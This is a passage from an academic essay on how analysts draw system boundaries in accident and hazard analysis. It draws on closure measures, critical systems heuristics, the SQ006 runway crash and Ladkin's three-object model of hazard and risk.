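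When an analyst moves a variable inside the boundary, the information the system gets from that variable no longer counts as coming from outside, but any outside influences on the variable now count as influences on the system. The enlarged system is more closed only if the move removes more outside information than it adds. Suppose the system is the depth of water on a runway, and the analyst adds the drains. This removes a large outside influence, but if the drains empty into a river that often backs up into them, the river now influences the system, and the larger system may be less closed than the smaller one. Krakauer and colleagues also use their measures to detect when a boundary is too wide. For example, adding a second animal's limbs to the first animal is unlikely to improve predictions of what the first will do.

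Closure concerns prediction, so a closed system need not be causally independent of its environment, as Krakauer and colleagues say explicitly. Chang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the environment determines the system's every state, and the system still counts as closed because it copies something that is itself predictable. A station clock that repeats the time of a master clock in another building is a case like this. Anyone who can read the station clock can predict what it will show in a minute, and looking at the master clock as well would not help. The station clock is therefore closed by the formula, even though it would stop if someone cut the cable connecting it to the master clock.

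### A link that opens once in a hundred steps

An invented example makes the danger easier to measure. Suppose a system is a single bit, either 0 or 1. At each step, the environment produces a new random bit, with 0 and 1 equally likely. A hidden link between the two opens with probability 0.01 at each step, for that step only. The system's bit flips if the link is open and the environment's bit is 1, and otherwise stays the same.

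To find the flow of information, we compare the uncertainty about the system's next state before and after looking at the environment. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For someone who knows only the system's present state, the probability of a flip is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the uncertainty is H(0.005), or about 0.0454 bits. Someone who can also see the environment's bit has no uncertainty half the time, when the bit is 0 and no flip is possible. The other half of the time, the bit is 1, the probability of a flip is 0.01, and the uncertainty is H(0.01), or about 0.0808 bits. The average is 0.0404 bits, so seeing the environment reduces the uncertainty by 0.0454 − 0.0404, or about 0.005 bits a step.

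That is very little. If the system is 0 and 1 equally often, its own present state supplies about 0.955 bits about its next state, roughly 190 times as much as the environment does. Most people would call this system closed or nearly closed, even though it would never flip without the link. If a step lasts a minute, the system will flip about seven times a day.

Accidents often happen through couplings that are weak or rare. The anti-theft device that stranded a ferry's passengers ordinarily had no connection with ferries, and records of rental cars being driven around town would not have revealed one. Near-decomposability has the same problem. The table for Simon's building lists only the strength of heat exchange, but a wall that insulates well can still have a gap under its door that lets smoke through in a fire.

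The formula fails here in two separate ways. It averages over everything the system normally does, so a rare influence counts for little even if it completely determines the outcome when it acts. It also has no term for harm, so the flow is 0.005 bits whether a flip misspells a name or opens a valve on a tank of chlorine.

Ashby's stricter test does slightly better than the formula. Suppose the experimenter adds the environment's bit to the list. From the state "system 0, environment 1", the system usually stays at 0 but flips to 1 once in a hundred times. A state with two successors fails Ashby's test, so the experimenter has to keep looking and may find the link. The formula is satisfied as soon as the bit is inside, provided that nobody has listed the link. But Ashby's test helps only if the experimenter sees a flip, and someone who watches the system for a hundred steps has about a 61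 per cent chance of seeing none.

### Closed under which conditions, and for how long?

A defender of closure can reply that an analyst need only calculate the flow for the conditions in which accidents happen, not for ordinary days. If we hold the link open and repeat the calculation, the environment's bit alone determines whether the system flips. Knowing that bit removes all the uncertainty about the next state, which is one full bit. The flow is therefore 1 bit, the most that a one-bit system can receive and about 200 times the earlier figure. By this test the system is wide open. An engineer could do the same test on the station clock by cutting the cable. The reply also fits the usual practice in hazard analysis, since analysts using Leveson's definition of a hazard already assume worst-case conditions in the environment.

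This is a good reply to the complaint about averages, because it shows that closure is a property of a system under stated conditions and that a single figure means little without them. But it works only for links that somebody suspects. The link in the example was hidden, and nobody can hold open a link they don't know exists. People list the accident conditions to test from what they know and can imagine, and no calculation on the records of normal operation can supply what they leave out.

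Even with the conditions settled, the flow will seldom be exactly zero, so someone has to choose the largest flow a system can have and still count as closed. The one-bit system counts as closed in normal operation if the limit is 0.01 bits a step but not if it is 0.001, and nothing about the bit or the link favours either figure. Sometimes the flows will fall into two well-separated groups, as they do in the invented building, and any sensible limit will give the same answer. Where they do not, the obvious basis for setting the limit is the harm that a wrong prediction could do.

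The length of a step matters as well. Krakauer and colleagues say that the choice of timescale is critical, because the regularities they look for are unlikely to show up over very short or very long periods. They hope that the search itself will help to show which timescales and variables are the right ones. Suppose an inspector looks at the one-bit system only once every hundred steps. On about 32 per cent of visits it will differ from what it was the time before. But the environment's bit at one visit is almost no help in predicting the system at the next, because ninety-nine other bits could have changed it since. The flow measured from visit to visit falls to about 0.00001 bits, so the system looks far more closed than before, although the environment has had a hundred times as many opportunities to change it between visits.

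A careful inspector would notice a problem, because the system's state has also become a poor predictor of its later state. The state at one visit now gives only about 0.1 bits of information about the state at the next, compared with 0.955 bits from one step to the next. The inspector could also record all the environment's bits between visits, and Krakauer and colleagues similarly extend their measures to longer histories, but someone would still have to decide how far back to go.

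The length of time the analysis should cover depends partly on who is exposed. Suppose that a step lasts a day and that each flip releases a little gas from a plant. A contractor who works there for a week has about a 3 per cent chance of being present for a release. A family that lives next door for thirty years can expect about 55 releases. The contractor could reasonably treat the plant as closed and the family could not, even though they would agree on every fact about the link.

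## The view that drawing a boundary is a value judgement

An analyst drawing one boundary for both the contractor and the family next door must decide whose exposure to the gas it should reflect. Some systems theorists think that every boundary involves such a decision, that the decision favours some people and concerns over others, and that whoever draws the boundary is answerable for it. Complexity theorists reach this view because complex systems are so hard to describe. Critical systems thinkers, who work mostly on planning and management, reach it by thinking about people who have to live with a plan but had no say in it.

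### Boundaries that exist but depend on the description

The complexity argument comes mainly from the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers. In *The Boundaries of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides, he describes complex systems as open, far from equilibrium, and whose histories matter. Their components interact non-linearly, so effects are not proportional to causes. Distant components can also affect each other through the components between them.

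Cilliers accepted that complex systems have boundaries. In *Boundaries, hierarchies and networks in complex systems* (2001), he discussed systems that make their own, as a living cell does when it produces the molecules of its membrane. Theorists call this *operational closure*. It concerns what a system produces, whereas informational closure concerns what an observer needs to know to predict the system. But Cilliers warned against overemphasising closure. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in OpenKM's *Boundaries of systems*, that a boundary depends on the system's own activity and is also "a product of the strategy of description involved".

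An airline's pilots, dispatchers and mechanics work together all day, which separates them from the bakery across the road however anyone describes them. It is less clear whether the airline includes the firm that loads its meals. An analyst would probably include that firm when studying food poisoning but not when studying engine failures.

Donella Meadows, a systems theorist whom OpenKM also quotes, held that no single boundary is the legitimate one, that people invent boundaries "for clarity and sanity", and that they get into trouble when they forget having done so. Cilliers's position is between hers and Simon's. In his introduction to Simon's *The architecture of complexity*, he suggests that complex systems might be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time, and leaves the details to be worked out. Simon's own example of a building offers one way to make sense of this, since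 its rooms can be treated as separate when forecasting the next hour but not when forecasting next week.

On this view, choosing where to draw a boundary is a value judgement, unlike choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because descriptions of people and their work have consequences for them. Cilliers and de Villiers make this point about theories of the self in *The Complex 'I'*. They argue that purely rational questions cannot be kept clearly apart from ethical ones, because how we think about people also determines how we behave towards them. The argument applies at least as well to accidents, where the investigators' description of a crash can affect who loses a licence and which airport gets new lights.

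### Several accounts instead of one

Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011) brought these ideas into accident investigation in *The complexity of failure*. They criticise an approach they call Newtonian, in which investigators work backwards from the outcome, expecting to trace the failure to a broken component, human or mechanical, and to arrive at the one true story. After a Trans World Airlines 747 crashed off New York, the investigators talked of looking for the "eureka part", the piece that would explain the loss of the whole aircraft, but according to Dekker and colleagues they never found it.

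Dekker and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner in a hangar is only complicated, because engineers can take it apart, put it back together and in principle describe it completely. In service it becomes part of a complex system. Tired crews fly it, procedures drift, and people with different languages and ideas about rank have to understand each other over the radio. These influences are far outside any engineering specification, and Dekker and colleagues say they make the system's boundaries fuzzy. The system's history matters too, and it also extends beyond the boundary.

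Any description of such a system can cover only some of its characteristics, and people in different positions will divide it up differently. Dekker and colleagues therefore argue that an investigator who picks out the "events" that led to an accident is constructing a story and has no objective way to select them. They recommend collecting several accounts, which will partly overlap and partly contradict each other, and learning from the differences.

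One example is Scott Snook's study of two American helicopters that American fighters shot down over northern Iraq. Snook first suspected the pilots, then the controllers who had watched it happen, then the task force that had failed to coordinate them. Each time he started angry and ended sympathetic, because people's actions looked normal from their position.

### Flight SQ006

Late on 31 October 2000, as a typhoon approached Taipei, Singapore Airlines flight SQ006, a Boeing 747, prepared to leave for Los Angeles. The controller cleared it for take-off on runway 05L. To get there, the pilots had to taxi past the end of a parallel runway, 05R, which was partly closed for construction and open only to taxiing aircraft. They turned onto 05R instead, began their take-off and hit construction equipment. Of the 179 people on board, 83 died.

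Dekker and colleagues use the accident to show how far an explanation can extend. They write that a critical taxiway light had burnt out, and that the explanation could stop there. It could also include Taiwan's exclusion from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets standards for airports. Taiwan is outside ICAO because the conflict between China's Communists and Nationalists has kept it out of the UN. On this longer account, the Chinese civil war helps to explain why international rules did not formally apply to the airport's lights and markings.

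The official investigation report, the Aviation Safety Council's *Crashed on a Partially Closed Runway During Takeoff* (2002), supports some of this. The Council, an independent agency of Taiwan's government, sorted its findings into three categories. "Probable causes" were factors that had operated in the accident, or almost certainly had. "Risks" were factors with the potential to degrade safety, and some had made the accident more likely, but the Council could not clearly show that they had operated in it. The Council called the rest "other findings".

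| If the explanation extends to | What the Council found | Category |
|---|---|---|
| The crew | They did not verify their route or confirm aloud which runway they had entered | probable cause |
| The taxiway light | It was out of order four days later; its state on the night is unknown | risk |
| The rest of the airport's lighting | One stretch of taxiway towards 05L had 4 centreline lights where it should have had 16 | risk |
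| Taiwan's aviation authority | It had no mechanism for an independent audit of the airport | risk |
| ICAO's own standards | They were unclear about closed runways that aircraft still use for taxiing | risk |
| Taiwan's position outside ICAO | Its aviation authority cannot take part in ICAO activities | risk |
| The Chinese civil war | Nothing | – |

Nobody knows whether the light was out when the aircraft passed it. Either way, the Council's explanation extends beyond the light to Taiwan's position outside ICAO, and one of the Council's recommendations is that ICAO consider admitting Taiwan as an observer. Dekker and colleagues present the narrow account and the wide one as alternatives, but the Council, an official body, had already published most of the wide one.

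The link between ICAO and the crash is also weaker than they suggest. ICAO membership alone would not have put a warning at the entrance to 05R, because the Council found no clear ICAO requirement for one there. The airport did fall short of ICAO's standards in some other ways, but Taiwan's own authority could have audited it against them without Taiwan being a member.

The accident produced two rival accounts. On the day the Council released its report, Singapore's Ministry of Transport published a reply, *Comments to the Final Report*. The ministry accepted that the crew had used the wrong runway but called the report incomplete and said that the airport's deficiencies were major contributory factors. As Taipei Times (2002) explained, much of the argument was about how to classify the factors. Seven of the Council's eight probable causes implicated the pilots and the eighth was the weather,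 while Singapore wanted the airport's failures moved up from "risk" to "probable cause".

The ministry's best evidence was that two other pilots had nearly made the same mistake, one of them the day before the accident. That suggests the layout could mislead a competent crew. The ministry also argued that the airport's later repairs proved the deficiencies had been major factors. This argument is weaker, because after 83 deaths on its runway an airport will fix whatever it can, whether or not the deficiencies had been major factors.

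The Council's findings also don't clearly separate the pilot from the airport. The Council lists as one of the probable causes that the captain gave most of his attention to the bright green lights leading onto 05R. It lists as one of the risks that those lights were closer together, and so more visible, than the ones leading to 05L. The Council had to decide to classify the captain's attention as a cause and the spacing of the lights as a risk.

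The two governments also disagreed about who should take part in the analysis. International rules allow states that join an investigation to take part in deliberations about causes, but a note lets the investigating state decide the form of participation. The Council excluded Singapore from the analysis to protect its own independence, though it circulated drafts and printed the objections in an appendix. The ministry said the exclusion went against international practice.

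The Council addressed ten recommendations to the airline and fourteen to Taiwan's own aviation authority, so it did not simply blame the other side. Still, two official bodies that had shared the same factual record gave different accounts of what mattered in it, as Dekker and colleagues would expect. Both bodies included the crew and the airport in their analysis. They disagreed over how much weight to give each, which an analyst has to decide even after everyone accepts the same boundary.

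### Whose interests, power and knowledge?

The Swiss systems theorist Werner Ulrich developed a method for examining such choices. In *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics* (2005), he uses the term *boundary judgement* for a decision about which facts and values count as relevant. He argues that every proposal is partial in two senses: it covers only part of what someone might consider, and it serves some parties better than others. Facts, values and boundaries also depend on each other. If an analyst widens the boundary, new facts become relevant, and they may change what people think is worth protecting.

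Ulrich provides twelve questions for making boundary judgements explicit, grouped under motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. People ask each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. The questions about the client and the decision maker are close to Churchman's, but Ulrich adds a distinction between people who are involved in a decision and people who are only affected by it.

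Suppose that a fertiliser plant stores ammonia, a toxic gas, next to a village. The company wants a larger tank, and its analysts have concluded that the larger tank is safe enough. One question from each group might get these answers:

| Question | In the company's analysis | What the villagers think it ought to be |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests does the plan serve? | the owners, staff and customers | also the people downwind |
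| Who can change the measure of success? | the plant manager | the manager and the local council together |
| Whose knowledge counts? | chemical engineers | also residents who know which houses cannot hear the siren |
| Who speaks for people who are affected but not involved? | nobody | a villager with access to the plant's records |

If the company accepts the third answer, the analysis has to include facts it had left out, such as how far the siren carries at night and who in the village could not leave quickly without help. The measure of success may also change, from the number of releases per year to the number of people who could escape one.

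An analyst who follows the control criterion takes the decision maker's control as given. In two of his questions about power, Ulrich also asks what the decision maker *ought* to control and what ought to remain outside the decision maker's control. The villagers might want the gas detectors at the fence to report to the council so that the company cannot switch them off. The company's present control over the detectors is then part of the dispute, so it cannot settle where the boundary goes.

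Ulrich thinks that experts and lay people meet as equals over boundary judgements. A villager needs no chemistry to ask "Who will hear the siren at three in the morning?", and by asking it shows everyone that the company's analysis left something out. Ulrich seems right about asking the question but not about answering it, which takes someone with a sound meter. He offers the questions only as a tool for criticism, and says that no theory or method can identify the right boundary. He treats the choice of which boundary to act on as a matter of legitimacy, not validity, and thinks democratic institutions should make it. He repeated this almost word for word in 2022.

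Leaving the choice to a legitimate process has two difficulties. Somebody has to decide who takes part, and Ulrich concedes that this is another boundary judgement that needs criticism. If only the village votes, the next village downwind has no voice. People in a fair process can also get the physics wrong. The whole district could agree, after open discussion, to leave an old drain out of the analysis, and ammonia could still run through it into the river.

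### People and issues in the margin

Gerald Midgley, another critical systems theorist, considered what happens when two groups draw different boundaries around the same problem, one wider than the other. The people and issues that only the wider boundary includes are in a *margin* between the two. In his account from the early 1990s, each boundary goes with a different set of values, and the groups' conflict becomes one over the status of whatever is in the margin. If people come to treat it as "sacred", the wider boundary prevails, but if they treat it as "profane", meaning unworthy of concern, they can keep to the narrower one. Midgley thought rituals then help keep the matter settled.

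At the fertiliser plant, the managers might draw the boundary at the fence, while the villagers would include the village. The villagers are then in the margin. The managers know the villagers are there, and their analysis may even give the distance to the nearest house, but it includes the houses only as a condition that makes a release worse. If the managers also think of the villagers as people who complain about everything, they have a reason to leave them in the margin. An annual open evening at which someone writes down complaints but nobody acts on them would be a ritual in Midgley's sense.

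Being in the margin is different from being in the environment, because Midgley is concerned with how much those who draw the boundary value the people in the margin. An analyst can put the village in the environment and still count deaths there as losses, so the village need not be in the margin. A contract cleaner who works inside the fence every night, but whom nobody invites to safety meetings, can be in the margin despite being part of the system.

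### Can a boundary be wrong?

Dekker and colleagues say that treating every boundary as a value judgement does not make all descriptions equally good. But they also say that there is no procedure for deciding which account is correct, and that some accounts give more interesting results than others, depending on the goals of the audience. This does not help much when people with different goals disagree, such as an airline's insurer and a dead passenger's sister.

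Dekker and colleagues wrote that the light had burnt out, but the Council's evidence does not establish that it had failed by the night of the accident. Pointing this out corrects a factual claim rather than offering a rival perspective. Their advice to investigators seems to assume that such corrections are possible, since they want investigators to gather as much information as they can and revise any conclusion that turns out to be flawed. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that there is no objective way to determine whose view is right. They would do better to say that an account can be wrong about whether a light was on, even if no single list of things to include is the correct one.

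Cilliers's work contains a similar tension. Van Der Merwe (2021), in *On Paul Cilliers' Approach to Complexity*, contrasts his post-structuralism, a philosophical outlook whose adherents distrust final descriptions, with his preference for using neural networks instead of explicit rules to model complex systems. Anyone who recommends one kind of model over another must think that some descriptions are better than others, and should explain what they are better at.

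Testing predictions can rule out many boundaries, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining ones to use. If an analysis of a plant leaves out the drain into the river, it will make false predictions about the river, whatever the analyst values. However, an analysis that stops at the plant's fence and one that includes the village can both be accurate about everything they cover, so the choice between them depends on whether the villagers' safety counts.

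Collecting more accounts does not settle that either, and an airport with money for one improvement still has to choose. It can look for a measure that would help whichever account is right. A clear warning at the entrance to 05R might have stopped a crew whether it turned there because of a failed light, the rain or inattention.

### Leveson's objections

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defends this kind of measure. It argues against the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that trouble spreads quickly. According to Dulac and colleagues, Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, and he was right that backups can make matters worse. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan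 as a safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safer one, or loosen the links between parts.

Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers usually cannot predict every way a complex system might fail. They argue that engineers can still prevent whole classes of accident by analysing hazards, and can limit the harm from accidents they have not foreseen. A ship's designers can provide lifeboats without listing every reason ships sink. Similarly, the fertiliser company could reduce the worst possible release by storing less ammonia, whether the release began with a cracked weld or a careless driver.

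This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that safety has to wait for a complete explanation, or that fuzzy boundaries make prevention hopeless. It is a weaker reply to the claim that drawing a boundary is a value judgement. A designer who provides lifeboats doesn't need to know why the ship will sink, but does need to know whom the lifeboats are for. Lifeboats with a seat for everyone on board don't help the crew of a fishing boat that the ship runs down. Dulac and colleagues concede something similar about risk. They use the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for the question of how much risk to accept, because it involves moral and political issues that engineers can inform but not settle.

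Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, criticises complexity theory more directly. She thinks it suits natural systems such as the weather, and communities that nobody designed, where order arises spontaneously and behaviour is hard or impossible to predict. In engineered systems, by contrast, people know the design, control the changes and can usually predict how the whole will behave. She extends this argument to many social systems, including aviation regulation, and concludes that complexity theory is a poor basis for making engineered systems safer.

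Dekker and colleagues could agree with Leveson about the aircraft itself, which they call merely complicated. They disagree about the aircraft in use, and SQ006 offers some support for each side. As Leveson would point out, people had designed the taxiways, the lighting and the rules, and better design could have corrected most of the faults that the Council listed. But the airport was using a partly closed runway as a taxiway, and ICAO's standards gave no adequate guidance for this. Leveson would probably call that a failure of control, which is fair. But it means that her statement about known designs and controlled changes describes how such systems ought to be, and investigators are often called in because a system was not like that.

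Even perfect knowledge of a design would not settle the question of values. An engineer can use the drawings of an ammonia tank to work out how much gas a crack would release, but not to decide whether it should count as a loss when pumps running all night keep the village awake. Leveson's criticism is about prediction and design. On the boundary itself, she is closer to her opponents than the argument suggests, since she and Thomas also call a system an abstraction that the analyst conceives.

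The claim that *every* boundary is a value judgement still seems too strong. Ashby's experimenter hardly favours anyone's interests by adding velocity to the list of variables for a pendulum. In accident analysis the claim is closer to the truth, because nobody can name the losses without first deciding who counts as a stakeholder. If the fertiliser company leaves everyone from the village off its list of stakeholders, its engineers could carry out every later step correctly and still produce an analysis that protects only the company.

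## Does moving the boundary change the risk or only what counts as a hazard?

In a passage that Ladkin quotes, Leveson wrote in 1995, "What constitutes a hazard depends upon where the boundaries of the system are drawn." A gas is equally poisonous wherever an engineer draws the boundary on a diagram, so moving the boundary should not make anyone safer. But if moving it only changes what people call a hazard, it is not obvious why engineers should care where it goes.

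Leveson made the point again in 2011, with the example of a chemical plant. Like the engineers at the nuclear plant, its designers would define the hazard as a chemical release and treat the wind and the neighbours as part of the environment. An analyst whose system included the local government would have more hazards to consider and more ways to deal with them, such as zoning laws and evacuation plans. Leveson adds that people tend to move closer to such plants over the years, to be near their jobs or because land beside a smelly plant is cheap. The hazard as the designers define it stays the same, but the risk rises because a release would reach more people.

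It is harder to tell whether the hazard can change while the risk stays the same. Leveson also describes an automatic door. For the door alone, the obvious hazard is that it closes on someone. In a building, there is also the hazard that people cannot get out during a fire, and on a train, the hazard that the door opens between stations. This is a good reason to look beyond the door, but in these examples the door's surroundings change along with the boundary. Someone can fall onto the track through a door on a moving train but not through the same door in an office, so the risk changes too. To find out what moving the boundary does by itself, we have to keep everything else fixed.

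### Three objects and one way to lose

Ladkin's model is small enough to use for this question, though he built it to show that the standard definitions of hazard and risk fail even in a very simple universe.

The universe contains three objects, x, y and z. Each is at stage 1, 2 or 3 and can only move forward, one stage at a time. Only one object moves at once, and all available moves are equally likely. Three digits describe a state, so 112 means that x and y are at stage 1 and z is at stage 2. The universe starts at 111, 112 or 113, each with probability 1/3. The only loss is state 123, and Ladkin gives it a severity of one, so the risk is the probability of reaching it.

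Ladkin gives the objects no meaning, but an example makes them easier to follow. Suppose x is a worker inspecting a tank from the inside. The worker is in the tank at stage 1, at the hatch at stage 2 and outside at stage 3. The inlet valve, y, is shut, then open, then locked shut. The pump, z, is off, then starting up, then running. The tank floods if the worker is inside with the valve open and the pump running. The inspection succeeds if the worker stays to see the valve open and lock shut without a flood. Because each move is random, about 30 per cent of inspections end in a flood and about 10 per cent succeed.

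Ladkin puts x and y inside the boundary and z outside. A contractor who supplied the worker and operated the valve might do the same, and treat the client's pump as part of the environment. Under Leveson's 1995 definition, a hazard is a system state that, together with conditions in the environment, leads inevitably to an accident. Ladkin takes "conditions" to include what the environment does as well as the state it is in. The hazard is then x = 1, y = 2, with the worker in the tank and the valve open, because the pump can cause the accident without any further change in x or y. The system's starting state, x = 1, y = 1, is not a hazard, because even if the pump is running, there is no flood until the valve opens, and the worker might leave first.

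The probabilities need only a little multiplication.

1. **Reaching the hazard.** The universe can go from 111 to 121, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. It can also go from 112 to 122. It is at 112 at some point with probability 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9, because it can start there or arrive from 111, so this route has probability 4/9 × 1/3 = 4/27. The total is 7/27.
2. **Loss through the hazard.** From 121 the pump has to make the next two moves, which gives 1/9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/81. From 122, when the universe has come there from 112, the pump has to make only one, which gives 4/27 × 1/3 = 4/81. The total is 5/81.
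3. **Loss that bypasses the hazard.** The universe is at 113 at some point with probability 1/3 + 4/27 = 13/27. The pump is already running and cannot move again, so the next move is equally likely to be the worker's or the valve's. If the valve opens, the tank floods at once. The probability is 13/27 × 1/2 = 13/54.

The probability of loss is 5/81 + 13/54 = 49/162, or about 30 per cent. Roughly four-fifths of the floods happen without the system ever being in its hazard state.

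### Moving the line

Ladkin doesn't move the boundary, so the following example extends his argument. Suppose the site's owner employs the worker and runs the pump, and the contractor only operates the valve. The owner would put x and z inside the boundary and leave y outside. The worker, the valve and the pump all behave as before.

The hazard is now x = 1, z = 3, with the worker in the tank and the pump running, because the valve can complete the accident on its own. The probability that the system reaches this state while loss is still possible, that is, before the valve locks shut, is 13/27. Half of those cases end in a flood, a probability of 13/54. The other floods bypass the owner's hazard because the valve is already open when the pump starts. Their probability is 5/81.

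If all three objects are inside the boundary, there is no environment to supply the worst-case conditions. No state makes a flood inevitable either, because even at 113 the worker has a 50% chance of moving first. Under this definition, then, no state of the enlarged system is a hazard.

| Inside the boundary | Hazard | Chance of reaching it while loss is still possible | Loss through it | Loss that bypasses it | Total loss |
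|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker and valve (x, y) | x = 1, y = 2 | 7/27 (26%) | 5/81 (6%) | 13/54 (24%) | 49/162 (30%) |
| Worker and pump (x, z) | x = 1, z = 3 | 13/27 (48%) | 13/54 (24%) | 5/81 (6%) | 49/162 (30%) |
| All three | none | – | 0 | 49/162 (30%) | 49/162 (30%) |

The total is the same in every row because it depends only on how the three objects move. Exchanging the valve for the pump prevents no floods, but it swaps the floods that pass through the hazard with those that bypass it.

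Putting the valve and pump inside the boundary and the worker outside again leaves no hazard, because nothing the worker does can complete the accident. In Ladkin's universe, nobody who has left the tank climbs back in. An analyst who left out the person in danger would therefore find no hazard in equipment that floods the tank in 30 per cent of inspections. If only the worker is inside the boundary, being in the tank is itself a hazard. That state occurs before every flood, but also in every successful inspection, so it can't be used to decide when to act.

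### Can the risk be calculated from the hazard?

In Leveson's definition, risk depends partly on the *danger*, the likelihood that a hazard leads to an accident. In Ladkin's model the severity is one and the length of exposure doesn't matter, so the 7/27 and the danger should be enough to calculate the risk. Ladkin concludes that they are not, for two reasons, one much better than the other.

Ladkin's weaker reason concerns only the 5/81 probability of a loss that passes through the hazard. If we get 5/81 by multiplying the probability of the hazard, 7/27, by the danger, the danger must be 5/21. Ladkin rejects this figure because the probability of every state, path and transition in the model has a denominator with no prime factors other than two and three, and 21 is divisible by seven. But 5/21 is a valid conditional probability. It is the fraction of runs reaching the hazard that go on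 to a flood, and the seven appears in its denominator because we divide by 7/27 to calculate it.

The figure of 5/21 is still awkward, as Ladkin noticed, because the hazard state covers two states of the universe. The chance of a flood is 1/9 from state 121 and 1/3 from state 122, and 5/21 is an average that depends on how often the universe enters the hazard by each route. The danger would be 1/6 if every inspection started with the pump off, and 1/3 if every inspection started with the pump at stage 2. The contractor therefore cannot treat the danger of "worker inside, valve open" as a fixed property of the system, because it also depends on how the client usually runs the pump.

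Ladkin's stronger reason is the bypass. Even with the right figure for the danger, multiplication gives only 5/81, while the risk is 49/162. Ladkin rejects defining risk as whatever the formula gives, because a bookmaker would win in the long run against anybody betting on that basis. An insurer that took the risk to be 5/81 and charged about £6 for a £100 policy against flooding would likewise lose money, paying out about £30 per policy.

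He also considers counting the loss state as part of the hazard, so that no path to the loss can bypass the hazard. The arithmetic can then work, but only if one already knows the probability of state 123, which it was meant to calculate.

Leveson reasonably replies that engineers identify hazards mainly to prevent them, not to calculate with them. At the moment of the flood, the worker is in the tank and the valve is open, so a contractor who made that combination impossible would prevent every flood, including those that bypass the hazard in Ladkin's sense. The owner could do the same by making it impossible for the worker to be in the tank while the pump is running. Either boundary is therefore good enough when engineers can eliminate the hazard.

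Those who control a system often cannot eliminate its hazards. In Ladkin's model, the valve has to be open before it can lock shut, so the contractor could eliminate the hazard only by giving up the inspection. Leveson excludes states that a system must normally be in, and a strict reading of that exclusion would even remove the contractor's hazard from the list. Ladkin calls the valve's required sequence logically incidental. That is true for the argument about definitions, but the sequence matters more for engineering, because plenty of useful work involves passing through a dangerous state.

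### Other definitions of hazard

A different definition might make hazards independent of the boundary. Ladkin discusses one from the US military standard MIL-STD-882, which defined a hazard as a condition that is prerequisite to a mishap. In his model, that covers 113 and 122, the two states from which a single move causes a flood. It excludes 121, because a run can reach 122 without passing through 121. These are states of the whole universe, so the hazards are the same wherever anyone draws the boundary.

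This definition also gives the right total. The universe visits 122 with probability 5/27 and 113 with probability 13/27, and multiplying each by the chance that a flood comes next gives 5/81 + 13/54. But Ladkin points out that the hazards are then just the accidents one move earlier, and an analyst might as well list the accidents. In a larger model, some prerequisites would have prerequisites of their own, and adding them up would count the same accident more than once.

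The 2012 version of the standard defines a hazard more loosely, as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, according to SEBoK's *System Safety*, part of an online guide to systems engineering. In the three-object universe, 111, 112, 113, 121 and 122 all count as hazards, since a flood is possible from each of them. The list again does not depend on the boundary, but it includes every possible starting state, so it does little to direct attention.

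Definitions that replace inevitability with a threshold of likelihood have a similar problem. If the threshold is low enough for the system's starting state to count as hazardous, a hazard is any system state from which a flood is possible. If the threshold is higher, the floods that come straight from the starting state still happen without the system first entering a hazardous state.

Ladkin's later definition, in *Definitions and Terminology*, may be the most promising, because it counts anything that substantially raises risk as a hazard, whether it is inside the system or outside it. To apply the definition, we need to know how likely each state is to lead to a flood eventually.

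| | Pump off | Pump starting | Pump running |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worker inside, valve shut** | 13% | 28% | 50% |
| **Worker inside, valve open** | 11% | 33% | flood |

With the valve shut, each change in the pump's state roughly doubles the risk. Opening the valve slightly lowers the risk if the pump is off, because the valve may lock shut before the pump starts. Opening it slightly raises the risk if the pump is starting and is disastrous if the pump is running. On this definition, the contractor should treat the pump as an environmental hazard, although it did not count as one under the 1995 definition. For the owner, the pump is part of the system, so it is a system hazard. Moving the boundary changes whether the pump is called an environmental hazard or a system hazard, but it is a hazard either way.

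This definition sets no threshold for "substantially", and somebody has to choose the baseline above which risk is raised. The main attraction of Leveson's definition was that it indicated who could do something about the hazard, and this one does not. Drivers, like pilots, already use "hazard" for things outside the vehicle, such as a pothole. Ladkin thinks it matters little whether "hazard" refers to the pothole or to driving at a speed at which the pothole is dangerous, as long as engineers have a word for each and consider both.

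The safety engineer John McDermid argued, more radically, that these terms can't be precisely defined. Ladkin replied that engineers would then need reliable guidelines for using the words, and asked why nobody could write those guidelines down and call them a definition. His reply seems fair, although, judging by the model, a precise definition can still pick out the wrong states.

### How a boundary can change the risk after all

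*OHA of a Pressure Tank* lists four ways to reduce the risk from a hazard: make the hazard less likely, reduce the system's exposure to it, make it less likely to lead to an accident, or make the accident less severe. Suppose the contractor and the owner in the tank example now act on the analysis, and each tries to reduce exposure to the hazard on their own list.

The contractor fits a valve that locks shut after opening, before anything else can move. No flood can then pass through the contractor's hazard, and the risk falls from 30 per cent to 24 per cent. The owner instead installs an alarm that sends the worker to the hatch as soon as the pump is running, before the valve can open. This eliminates the floods that pass through the owner's hazard, and the risk falls to 6 per cent. The alarm also doesn't prevent any successful inspections, because once the pump is running with the valve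 still shut, the inspection can no longer succeed. If both make their changes, the tank never floods.

Redrawing the boundary left the worker's risk at 30 per cent, but it produced a different list of hazards, which led to a different piece of equipment and so to a different risk. The owner's change works better here only because of the invented numbers. If every inspection started with the pump off, slightly more than half of the floods would involve the contractor's hazard, and the contractor's change would be better.

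The contractor could also have prevented every flood that bypasses the hazard by refusing to open the valve while the pump was running. This would only have required asking the client about the pump. But "worker inside, valve shut" is not on the contractor's list of hazards, so the list gives no reason to ask. A sensible engineer would probably ask anyway. Using STPA might also lead the contractor to ask, since opening the valve with the pump running is an unsafe control action.

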